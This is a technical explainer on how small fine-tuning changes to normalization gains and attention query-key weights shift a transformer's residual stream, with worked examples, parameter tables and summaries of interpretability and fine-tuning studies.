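# How small changes to normalization gains and attention weights shift a transformer's residual stream

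## How transformer layers read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each, and revises those vectors layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, while its activations are the vectors it computes as it processes a particular text. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data, so that it follows instructions, solves maths problems or refuses certain requests. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training.

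Fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, and reinforcement learning often leaves many stored weights unchanged, but the activations can still change a great deal. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 28-layer model on worked maths problems. The weights changed by about 0.5% of their overall size from the original model. On the same prompts, the activations at the last prompt token changed by 87% of theirs, averaged over the layers. Another run from the same starting model, with training data that spelled out theorems and the conditions for using them, changed the weights more (0.6%) but the activations less (28%).

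These figures describe one checkpoint and one training method, LoRA, which adds a small trainable update to frozen weight matrices. They are not typical values. But the reversal shows that the size of an activation change depends on more than the size of the weight change. It also depends on which weights change and what they multiply, and that depends on how the layers connect.

### The residual stream

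The vector that the model keeps for each token is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then processes each token's vector separately. In most current models, a sublayer of either kind performs the same update:

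x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(norm(x_l))

Here x_l is the residual stream just before sublayer l, norm is a rescaling step, and F_l is the attention or MLP computation. "Reading" means multiplying the rescaled stream by a weight matrix, and "writing" means adding the result back to the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) therefore measures a layer's contribution as the stream after the layer minus the stream before it.

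Applying the update repeatedly gives a plain sum. After n sublayers,

x_n = x_0 + F_0(norm(x_0)) + F_1(norm(x_1)) + … + F_{n−1}(norm(x_{n−1}))

Each sublayer adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. A later sublayer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. So if fine-tuning changes what one sublayer adds, the change stays in the stream and becomes part of the input to every later sublayer.

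### Normalization and its gains

The stream tends to grow longer as sublayers add to it, so the model rescales it before each read. There are two common formulas, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out side by side:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

The d coordinates of the vector x have mean μ and variance σ². The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gain g and the shift b, each a vector of d numbers. RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use, drops the mean subtraction and the shift, so the gain is its only trained parameter.

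If the residual stream holds x = (3, 4, 0, 0), its RMS is 2.5, so normalization with every gain at 1 outputs (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). Doubling x would not change this output, because normalization removes the vector's overall length. Lowering the second gain to 0.5 changes the output to (1.2, 0.8, 0, 0). The sublayer then receives the second coordinate at half its previous value, although the stream still holds (3, 4, 0, 0).

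A matrix multiplication normally follows the gain, and the two steps can be combined into one. If x̂ is the normalized vector before the gain and diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, then W(g ⊙ x̂) = (W diag(g)) x̂. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points this out for the query, key and value matrices of attention. Changing one gain therefore has exactly the same effect as rescaling the corresponding column of every matrix applied to the gain's output.

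All this assumes that normalization comes before the sublayer. Other designs put it elsewhere, and a gain then does a different job.

| Placement | Update | What the gain scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sublayer (pre-norm) | x + F(norm(x)) | What the sublayer reads | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 |
| After the residual addition (post-norm) | norm(x + F(x)) | The whole stream | The original 2017 transformer |
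| On the sublayer's output, before the addition | x + norm(F(x)) | What the sublayer writes | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| On both input and output (peri-norm) | x + norm(F(norm(x))) | Reads and writes, with separate gains | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

Papers disagree on how to classify OLMo 2's normalization. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) coined the name *Peri-LN*, in the paper of that title, for normalizing both the input and the output of each sublayer, and counted OLMo 2 as an example. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) classifies it the same way. But the model's developers, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), give a formula in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that normalizes only the output, and say that they moved the normalization there from the input. OLMo 2 also applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys, which adds gains that act on the attention scores.

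Overlooking where a model applies normalization can cause visible errors in analysis. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the attention output of OLMo 3 into contributions from individual attention heads. The reconstruction came to 3.05 without the output normalization and 0.9999 once the normalization and its gain were included, where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 didn't need this correction because it has no normalization between its attention heads and the residual stream.

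### Where attention reads and what it writes

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. For a head of width k, the computation at token i is:

A_ij = softmax over j of (W_Q x̂_i) · (W_K x̂_j) / √k

output_i = W_O (A_i1 W_V x̂_1 + A_i2 W_V x̂_2 + …)

In these two lines, x̂ includes the gain. The head compares token i's query vector with the key vectors of token i and each earlier token j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors, and W_O maps the average back into the stream.

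W_Q and W_K appear only in the first line and W_V and W_O only in the second, so Elhage and colleagues treat a head as two separable parts. The query-key weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the value-output weights determine what it copies and writes. With the attention weights fixed at their values from one run, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it attends to.

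Suppose an attention head at the word "it" attends mostly to "dog" and slightly to "ball". Fine-tuning the query-key weights could swap those proportions, so that "it" receives mostly information from "ball". Fine-tuning the value-output weights could instead change which properties of the dog the head copies to "it", without changing the proportions. Both change the vector the head adds to the residual stream at "it".

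Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, sort the matrices by whether their input or output side connects to the residual stream. W_Q, W_K, W_V and the MLP's input matrices read from the stream, while W_O and the MLP's output matrix write directly to it. The results of W_V and the MLP's input matrices return to the stream only through an output matrix, so "value-output" covers both a matrix that reads, W_V, and one that writes, W_O.

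### Concept directions, probes and steering vectors

A concept in a language model often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, and much research on the internals of these models relies on this finding. A common way to estimate this direction is to average the activations on texts where the concept is present and subtract the average on texts where it is absent. A probe is a linear classifier that detects whether a concept is present by comparing a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. A steering vector is a vector added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

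In a two-coordinate example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) be the direction for "this text is in French", and suppose a probe classifies the text as French when v · x exceeds 1.5. The activation x = (2, 1) scores 2.0, so the probe classifies the text as French. Adding −v as a steering vector changes the activation to (1.4, 0.2), which scores 1.0, so the probe no longer classifies the text as French.

The same method works in real models. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, which can either write out long reasoning before it answers or answer directly. They subtracted its average activation in direct mode from its average in reasoning mode and added the difference at layer 18 of 36 while the model was in direct mode. Accuracy on 90 competition maths problems rose from 0.19 to 0.60, but about a quarter of the responses now ran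 into the length limit.

### Drift, and changes that are not drift

Drift is the change in the residual stream on the same input between two checkpoints. For an input s and sublayer l,

drift_l(s) = x′_l(s) − x_l(s)

where the prime marks the fine-tuned checkpoint. Holding the text fixed is essential. A fine-tuned model tends to write different responses, and comparing activations on each model's own responses would mix the effect of new weights with the effect of new words. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by feeding both checkpoints the same recorded text, token for token.

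Peng and colleagues divide the length of the drift by the length of the original activation and average over prompts. In their ordinary fine-tuning run, this ratio was 6% after the first layer, peaked at 142% near the top of the network and ended at 106%. The ratio can exceed 100% even if the activation's length stays the same, since two perpendicular vectors of equal length differ by 141% of that length.

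A percentage like this leaves out the drift's direction, which determines how a drift of a given size affects a probe. In the French example, a drift of (−0.8, 0.6) has length 1 and leaves the score at exactly 2.0. A drift of (−0.6, −0.8) also has length 1, but it lowers the score to 1.0 and flips the answer. Splitting drift into a part along a concept direction and a part perpendicular to it is more informative. Zhu and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning in direct mode, the average activation of Qwen3-8B moved along the reasoning direction by 0.56 of that direction's length and perpendicular to it by 0.58. Because they averaged over tokens before subtracting, these numbers measure the common shift, the part of the drift that all the inputs share.

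A layer can also respond differently to an unchanged activation. Suppose fine-tuning changes only W_Q in layer 20. The stream entering layer 20 is identical in both checkpoints, so drift there is zero and any probe gives the same readings. But the heads attend to different tokens and add different vectors, so drift begins at the output of that attention sublayer. In the extreme case, fine-tuning changes only the gain of the final normalization, just before the model turns the stream into predictions. The predictions change with no drift anywhere in the stream, so comparing activations alone would not reveal the change.

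The two effects separate exactly. Let F be a sublayer together with its normalization:

F′(x′) − F(x) = [F′(x′) − F(x′)] + [F(x′) − F(x)]

The difference F′(x′) − F(x′) compares the new and old weights on the same input, which is how *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) defines the effect of fine-tuning on an MLP. The difference F(x′) − F(x) is the change in the old weights' output when the input changes from x to x′. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction by measuring the change in the residual stream separately from the change in the token predictions that a readout method derives from the stream.

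Zhu and colleagues applied this kind of split to each matrix that writes into the stream. More than 99% of the shift came from the original weights acting on changed inputs, and under 1% came directly from the updates to those matrices. The smaller figure leaves out the indirect effects of weight updates, which the split counts as changed inputs, so it does not show that the updates inside each layer are unimportant. Updates to the query, key and value weights change the input to W_O in the same head, and an update to a writing matrix in an early layer changes the inputs of every later layer. The researchers regard the large share of the original weights as a general property of a small update whose effect spreads through a large network.

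### How few of the weights are gains

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama 3.1 8B as having 32 layers, a width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a total of 8.03 billion parameters for the model. Each layer has one gain vector before attention and one before the MLP, and there is a final one before the output, for a total of 65 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

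| Part of the model | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization gains | 266,240 | 0.003% |
| Query-key weights | 671 million | 8.4% |
| Value-output weights | 671 million | 8.4% |
| MLP weights | 5.64 billion | 70.2% |
| Token embeddings and output matrix | 1.05 billion | 13.1% |

*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) counts four gain vectors per layer in peri-norm models and two in pre-norm models. A peri-norm model of the same shape would therefore have about twice as many gains, but their share would still be under 0.01%.

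Each gain has a much larger effect than its share of the parameters suggests. In this model, a single gain before attention scales one column each of W_Q, W_K and W_V, or 6,144 weights in all, and a single gain before the MLP scales 28,672. Raising either gain by 10% has exactly the same effect as raising all the weights it scales by 10%, but it counts as only one changed parameter. This follows from algebra and doesn't show how far fine-tuning moves the gains. The drift in Qwen3-8B doesn't show this either, because Zhu and colleagues trained adapters only on the linear layers and left the gains unchanged.

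## Changing normalization gains re-weights what a layer reads

Each gain multiplies one coordinate of the normalized residual stream, and a concept direction usually spreads over many coordinates. If fine-tuning raises some gains and lowers others, the next sublayer receives the components of the concept in different proportions. In a pre-norm model, this can happen even if the residual stream itself stays the same.

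Suppose the stream holds some amount of a concept direction v. Division by the RMS scales every direction by the same factor, so the formulas here leave it out. The weight matrix W after the gains receives g ⊙ v and reads the concept as W diag(g) v. If fine-tuning changes the gains to g + Δg and leaves W alone, this reading changes by

W diag(Δg) v

This is exact, because the RMS depends on the stream and not on the gains.

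A four-coordinate example shows the effect. Let v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), let every gain be 1, and let W have two rows, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), each feeding one unit of the next layer. The first unit responds to v with 2.0, and the second responds with 0 because its positive and negative weights cancel. If the first gain rises to 1.2, diag(Δg) v is (0.1, 0, 0, 0), which W maps to (0.1, 0.1), so the units respond with 2.1 and 0.1. The first unit has become slightly more sensitive to the concept, and the second now responds to it when it previously did not.

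LayerNorm also has a shift, b. Changing it by Δb adds the same vector, W Δb, to the layer's reading of every token in any text, whereas the effect of a gain change depends on the residual stream at that token.

### Folding a gain into the weights that follow it

A gain only rescales one column in each matrix that reads it, so software can store the rescaled matrices and drop the gain. In the usual pre-norm layout, which *MXNorm* (2026) describes, these are the query, key and value matrices in attention, or the input and gate matrices in the MLP. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) derives the same simplification for LayerNorm, whose shift becomes part of the next layer's bias. It writes activations as rows, so each gain scales a row of the matrix instead of a column.

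Folding can lead researchers to attribute a gain change to the attention weights. The experiments in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) used TransformerLens, a library for studying language model internals, which folds the normalization weights by default when it loads a model. Researchers who compare the query matrices of two checkpoints loaded this way will see a gain change as a change in the query weights. The same columns of the key and value matrices will also change, in the same proportions.

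The split between a gain and the matrices after it is also partly arbitrary. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column in every matrix it feeds into leaves the model's outputs the same. During full fine-tuning, changes in those columns may therefore cancel or strengthen the effect of a change in the gain. For the same reason, a module that researchers move into another model can receive wrongly scaled inputs if the gains there differ.

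*Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) merges each gain into the next matrix to save memory during fine-tuning. The merged model has no separate gains to train. It can still reach the same functions, but matching a change to one gain means changing thousands of weights together.

### How far a gain change rotates a concept

A gain change can alter how strongly a sublayer reads a concept, and it can also rotate the direction that the sublayer receives. A short calculation separates the two. Let r_i be the new gain at coordinate i divided by the old one, and let p_i be the share of the squared length of g ⊙ v that lies on that coordinate. Take the mean m and the standard deviation s of the ratios r_i, weighting each by p_i. Then the concept arrives m times as strong along its old direction, and the angle θ between its old and new directions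 satisfies

tan θ = s / m

So the rotation depends only on how unevenly the gains change across the coordinates the concept uses. In the four-coordinate example, m is 1.05 and s is 0.087, which gives a rotation of 4.7 degrees.

| Change to the gains | Rotation of the concept |
|---|---|
| All gains up 10% | None |
| Independent random changes of about 1%, concept spread over many coordinates | About 0.6° |
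| One gain down 20%, on a coordinate with 1/4,096 of the concept's squared length | 0.2° |
| One gain down 20%, on a coordinate with half of the concept's squared length | 6.3° |

Scaling all the gains by the same factor still affects an MLP's output, because it makes every input larger or smaller and the MLP's response is not linear. In attention, the gain enters both the query and the key, so raising all gains by 10% typically raises the scores by 21%. Before the output matrix, a uniform change acts like temperature, making the model's predictions more or less confident without changing their order.

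Random changes to the gains have little effect because they mostly average out. After a rotation of 0.6 degrees, a unit in the next layer that did not respond to the concept before picks up at most about 1% of it. The angle stays near 0.6 degrees whether the concept spreads over 400 coordinates or 4,000, so a wider model does not produce a larger rotation. Changing a single gain can have a much larger effect, but only if the concept is concentrated on that gain's coordinate. If the concept lies entirely on that coordinate, changing the gain strengthens or weakens the concept but cannot rotate it.

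Comparing whole gain vectors can easily miss a change of this kind. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares normalization weights before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. The paper reports a cosine similarity of about 1 and interprets it as near-uniform scaling. But independent random changes of 1% would give a similarity of 0.99995. Halving one of 4,096 equal gains would give 0.99997, and would rotate a concept's vector by 18 degrees if half of its squared length were on that coordinate. The similarity rules out large changes across many gains, but it doesn't show that the remaining changes are uniform or harmless.

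### Where the change enters the residual stream

Where the normalization is placed determines whether a gain change immediately affects the stream. The earlier vector (3, 4, 0, 0) normalizes to (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), and a probe that reads the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a score of 2.0 on the normalized vector. Halving the second gain changes the normalized vector to (1.2, 0.8, 0, 0) and lowers the score to 1.36.

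In a pre-norm model, the normalized vector exists only inside the sublayer, so the stream still holds (3, 4, 0, 0) and a probe on the stream gives the same score as before. The gain change reaches the stream only when the sublayer adds its output, after W and the rest of the sublayer have transformed the change. The resulting shift may point along the original concept direction or an unrelated one, or it may be close to zero if the rest of the sublayer hardly uses that coordinate.

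In a post-norm model, the normalized vector becomes the new stream. The probe's score immediately falls from 2.0 to 1.36, and everything that earlier sublayers wrote to the second coordinate shrinks by half, including information unrelated to the concept. If the model normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it, as OLMo 2 does, the halved gain affects only that sublayer's contribution, and the part of the probe's score that comes from it falls from 2.0 to 1.36. Peri-norm models combine this case with the pre-norm one.

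When a gain is applied to a sublayer's input, its possible effect on the stream also depends on how much the sublayer writes. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) describes an extreme case in a model that grew deeper during training. With pre-norm, the last block rotated the stream by only about 5.6 degrees, and bypassing the block changed the loss by 0.02. A small gain change inside such a block can alter only a fraction of an already small write. Post-norm blocks in the same comparison changed the stream more.

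### Outlier dimensions in BERT

BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts missing words, is post-norm, so its gains scale the whole stream. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where both the gain and the shift of a layer's last normalization were at least three standard deviations from their means, in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, 2 of the 768 coordinates met this test. They then set the gain and shift at these coordinates to zero in all 12 layers and measured the loss (lower is better) on Wikipedia text. For RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, they had to relax the threshold to two standard deviations.

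| Coordinates set to zero in every layer | Numbers changed | Loss, BERT-base | Loss, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| Two random coordinates | 48 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| The most damaging outlier | 24 | 3.33 | 5.23 |
| Both outliers | 48 | 4.53 | 7.85 |

Those 48 numbers are less than 0.0001% of either model. Zeroing these outliers did more damage than zeroing the largest gains or shifts because the outliers sit at the same coordinate in layer after layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest gains in BERT-base wherever they occurred, along with their shifts, the loss rose only to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest shifts with their gains raised it to 3.42. Zeroing the outliers in the last layer alone did little harm, and the loss grew as the researchers included earlier layers.

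This fits the algebra. In a sample of Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates, so a gain there scales much of the magnitude of those tokens' vectors. If the values are also similar from token to token, changing that gain mostly shifts the vectors by the same amount.

In the same study, the effect of zeroing both outliers depended on whether it was done before or after fine-tuning. Zeroing them afterwards lowered scores by 44 points on a sentence-similarity task and by 32 on a grammar task. Zeroing them beforehand left scores on the nine measures only 0.7 to 2.9 points below normal after fine-tuning, because the other weights had learned to make up for the missing coordinates. A large effect from changing gains in a finished model therefore doesn't mean the same change would matter as much during training.

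The experiment also doesn't settle what happens in current models. Kovaleva and colleagues removed gains entirely instead of changing them slightly, and they also removed the shifts, which RMSNorm models don't have. In GPT-2, the only pre-norm model in the study, they zeroed weights in the MLP's output layer instead of gains, and zeroing one coordinate raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2.

### Training only the normalization layers

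In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qi, Ruan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models by training only the normalization gains and shifts, about 0.03% of the parameters. They called the method LN-tuning. On eight language-understanding tasks, BERT-large averaged 76.1 with LN-tuning, compared with 79.9 for full fine-tuning and 74.8 for training all of the model's bias terms. The method also worked on GPT-2, a pre-norm model whose gains act only on sublayer inputs. It scored 64.1 on a text-generation benchmark, compared with 65.1 for full fine-tuning.

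Combining LN-tuning with other methods gave mixed results. Adding it to prefix-tuning, which trains extra keys and values for attention, raised the BERT-large average from 78.3 to 79.8. Adding it to small trainable modules in the MLP lowered the average slightly, from 78.2 to 77.8 in one case.

ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, fine-tuned all of BERT-large on eight tasks and averaged the absolute change in each component's parameters. On most tasks, the normalization at the end of each layer changed most. This measure favours gains, though. A gain is typically close to 1 and an entry in a weight matrix is typically a few hundredths, so the same absolute change is a much smaller relative change for the gain.

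ValizadehAslani and Liang then trained only those normalization layers, 51,202 parameters in all, and compared the result with training the same number of randomly chosen parameters. Averaged over nine test scores, full fine-tuning reached 0.809, normalization-only training 0.792 and the random control 0.757. Training normalization parameters was clearly better than training random ones, but much of the performance doesn't depend on choosing them. They also estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each parameter before fine-tuning, and found more sensitivity to the shifts than to the gains. Some of LN-tuning's success in BERT may therefore come from shifts, so the results don't carry over directly to RMSNorm models.

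*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that a network with random, frozen weights can exactly reproduce any target network of width d when only its normalization parameters are tuned. The random network needs twice as many layers as the target, and every other layer must have width d². The proof uses the product W₂ diag(g) W₁, in which the gains g sit between two random matrices. A d × d target matrix has d² entries, and the wide layer supplies d² gains, which is enough to solve for every entry.

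The theorem's conditions are far from those of fine-tuning. It applies to simple ReLU networks without attention and to input vectors of limited length. It treats the normalization mean and variance as constants, while a transformer computes them afresh for each token. Each gain scales a matrix's output, whereas a pre-norm gain scales a matrix's input. The frozen network must also be much larger than its target, either wider or, in a second version of the theorem, deeper. Giannou and colleagues prove that suitable gains exist, but not that training would find them. The theorem shows that scaling coordinates is not inherently a weak operation, but it doesn't predict what a small gain change does in a pretrained model.

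### Training only the gains of a reasoning model

A more recent test used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards correct ones. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, on about 17,400 maths problems and compared results on six maths benchmarks. The model uses RMSNorm, so training its normalization layers means training only their gains.

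| Training method | Share of parameters trained | Published average | Plain mean of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0% | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Normalization only | 0.0035% | 41.8 | 36.1 |
| LoRA | 1.55% | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | 100% | 44.9 | 38.8 |

In the published averages, training only the normalization gains improved the score by 1.3 points, compared with 4.4 points for full training. But these averages don't match the benchmark scores reported with them. In a plain mean of those scores, normalization-only training is slightly below the base model and LoRA is equal to the base model. Only full training improves on the base model by both measures.

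Yin and colleagues conclude that training only scaling vectors leaves the model too little freedom to learn complex reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the learning rate was too low. They used the same rate, 0.00001, for every method and trained for 1,024 steps. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, a parameter changes by at most about the learning rate in one step. Even if every step moved a gain in the same direction, the total change would be only about 0.01, and rounding could remove part of that.

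If every ratio r_i lies between 0.99 and 1.01, the formula for the angle limits any concept's rotation at a single read to about 0.6 degrees, however the gain changes line up with the concept. Earlier work used higher learning rates, which let the gains change much more. ValizadehAslani and Liang used rates of 0.0001 to 0.001, 10 to 100 times higher, and Qi and colleagues went up to 0.01 because LN-tuning needed larger rates on some datasets. The RLVR result therefore provides little evidence about what larger gain changes could do.

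One result in the same comparison is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The IA³ method trains vectors that rescale the keys, the values and the MLP's internal activations. It started from scales of 1 and used the same learning rate, so its scales should also have moved by no more than about 0.01. Yet its published average score fell to 22.3, barely half the base model's. Either small changes of scale can do serious damage when training coordinates them across layers, or something else went wrong in that run, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

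### Evidence in current models

A study of steering vectors comes closer to concept directions. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to improve maths performance. They repeated this for each of the 28 layers. The vector worked well at most layers, but average accuracy was only about 21% at layers 23 and 24, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. The researchers then trained vectors at successive points between layers 24 and 25. Placing the vector just after layer 25's input normalization restored performance, so this normalization had been limiting the vector's effect.

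This shows that normalization in a current pre-norm model can weaken a useful direction, but not that the gains are responsible. Low gains on the coordinates that the vector uses would weaken it, but so would a very long residual stream vector, because normalization divides everything by the RMS. Sinii and colleagues placed the vector after both the division and the gains, and they didn't change any gains.

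Division by the RMS can re-weight a layer's input even if the gains don't change. If drift adds a component that is orthogonal to the existing stream and equal to it in length, the RMS rises by a factor of 1.41, and the next sublayer reads every older feature at 71% of its former strength. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a two-layer model whose normalization has no gains. Training on new facts pushed the activations for all old facts in the same direction. As that common shift grew, normalization scaled down the parts that distinguished one fact from another, and the model could no longer recall many of the old facts.

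Palit and colleagues also come closest to attributing drift to particular weights. In a small transformer without MLPs, they found that the value-output weights accounted for most of the common shift and the query-key weights for little of it. Their main text gives no figure for gains. No published study appears to have changed only the gains of a current language model and measured how its concept directions moved. Researchers could run this test with little compute by copying the gains of a fine-tuned checkpoint into the original model and leaving every other weight unchanged.

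## Changing query and key weights alters where attention reads from

Changing only the query or key weights alters just the proportions in which each head mixes the tokens, whereas changing the gain before attention alters the queries, keys and values together. A small change to the query or key weights can shift those proportions a lot or hardly at all, depending largely on how close the attention scores already were.

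### From a weight change to an attention change

Let x̂_i be the normalized vector at token i before the gain, and let G be the matrix diag(g). In a head of width k, the score that determines how much token i attends to token j is

s_ij = (W_Q G x̂_i) · (W_K G x̂_j) / √k

Most current models also rotate the query and the key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Fine-tuning doesn't change that rotation, so these formulas leave it out. If W_Q changes by ΔW_Q and W_K by ΔW_K while the inputs stay the same, the score changes by approximately

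Δs_ij ≈ [(ΔW_Q G x̂_i) · (W_K G x̂_j) + (W_Q G x̂_i) · (ΔW_K G x̂_j)] / √k

The approximation drops the product of the two changes, which is tiny when both are small. A change to the query affects a score only if it has a component along the corresponding key, so if ΔW_Q adds only a component perpendicular to every key in the text, none of the scores change.

The softmax then turns token i's scores into attention weights p_1, p_2 and so on. Its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, is diag(p) − ppᵀ, so for small changes

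Δp_j ≈ p_j (Δs_j − Σ_l p_l Δs_l)

A token gains attention only if its score rises by more than the average score change, weighted by current attention. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves attention unchanged. This holds exactly for a constant of any size, because the softmax divides out the common factor.

If training adds the same vector to every token's key, all the scores for a given query change by the same amount, so the changes cancel and attention stays the same. In most current models they cancel only partly, because position-dependent rotation makes the amount vary with distance. Adding a fixed vector to the query does change attention, because the keys differ and the scores change by different amounts.

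The value vectors v_j stay the same, so the head's output changes by

Δoutput = W_O Σ_j Δp_j v_j ≈ W_O Σ_j p_j Δs_j (v_j − v̄)

where v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The changes in attention sum to zero, so the head only re-mixes existing value vectors. In the earlier example of "dog" and "ball", moving 10 percentage points of attention from "dog" to "ball" changes the output by 0.1 × W_O(v_ball − v_dog). If the two tokens have nearly the same value vector, the output hardly moves.

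### Near-ties, saturated heads and long texts

When attention is split between two tokens, one token's share p changes at the rate p(1 − p) as its score rises. The rate is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when one token has 99% of the attention. Raising one score by 0.4 moves an even split to 60–40, but a 99% share only to 99.3%. Small weight changes therefore shift attention much more in near-ties than in saturated heads, which give almost all their attention to one token.

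The effect also depends on the length of the text. Suppose one token scores 8 and 1,000 others score 0. The first token gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 1,000), or 75% of the attention. A 5% rise in all the gains multiplies every score by 1.05² = 1.1025, because the gain scales both the query and the key. The first token's score becomes 8.82 and its share rises to 87%, which cuts the other tokens' combined share by about half. The linear formula predicts 90%, so it is inaccurate for a change of this size. With one competitor instead of 1,000, the same rise in the gains would move the first token's share only from 99.97% to 99.99%.

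Uniform scaling can't break an exact tie, since equal scores stay equal. It most affects heads like the one in this example, where one token clearly gets the most attention but the others still get a substantial share. The 5% rise also makes every value vector 5% longer, so only part of the change in the head's output comes from the change in where it reads.

In models such as OLMo 2, the separate normalization of queries and keys cancels any uniform scaling of W_Q, W_K or a gain before them. Raising all the gains before W_Q and W_K by 5% would therefore leave the share at 75%. Only the gains after this normalization could raise it to 87%. Weight changes then matter to the extent that they change the direction of the query or key or, if the model normalizes all heads together, its length relative to the other heads. If the model normalizes each head separately and the gains after normalization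 are all 1, no score can exceed √k, which is 11.3 for a head of width 128.

### Attention temperature and singular values

Multiplying all the scores by one number is the same as changing the attention temperature T, which divides the scores before the softmax. A temperature above 1 spreads attention more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. The factor of 1.1025 in the example corresponds to a temperature of 0.91.

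He and Cao found evidence of such scaling in fine-tuned models. They used the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions (the columns of V), a stretch factor for each (the singular values in Σ) and matching output directions (the columns of U). They compared each of four base models with an instruction-tuned assistant and a reasoning model made from it. The reasoning models were trained by distillation, meaning fine-tuning on long worked solutions from a larger model.

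Within each matrix, fine-tuning multiplied nearly all the singular values by almost the same factor. If W_Q and W_K both scale by α, the attention scores scale by α² and the temperature is 1/α². The table gives the average factor for each matrix and the resulting temperature, which is 1 divided by the product of the W_Q and W_K factors.

| Fine-tuned model | W_Q | W_K | Implied temperature | W_O |
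|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.907 | 0.908 | 1.21 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.907 | 0.910 | 1.21 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.01 | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.06 | 1.355 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.984 | 0.982 | 1.03 | 1.380 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.004 | 0.990 | 1.01 | 1.411 |
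| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.994 | 0.990 | 1.02 | 1.395 |

Only the two instruction-tuned maths models show a large change. In the 1,000-token example, a temperature of 1.21 would cut the leading token's share from 75% to 42%, while 1.01 would leave it at about 74%. These temperatures are accurate only if the gains didn't change, but He and Cao found that the overall size of the gain vectors varied somewhat after fine-tuning. Any change in the gains affects the scores twice, through both the queries and the keys.

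The factor for W_O stands out in all four reasoning models, at 1.36 to 1.41. A larger W_O can't change attention in its own head, but it enlarges the head's contribution to the residual stream, which can affect attention in later layers. He and Cao gave the fine-tuned models the base models' singular values, which removed this factor. Attention barely changed in the Qwen models but became more spread out in the Llama reasoning model. They suggest that the larger W_O makes reasoning models more confident in a few tokens and less likely to stop, which would lengthen their answers, but they didn't test this by changing W_O alone.

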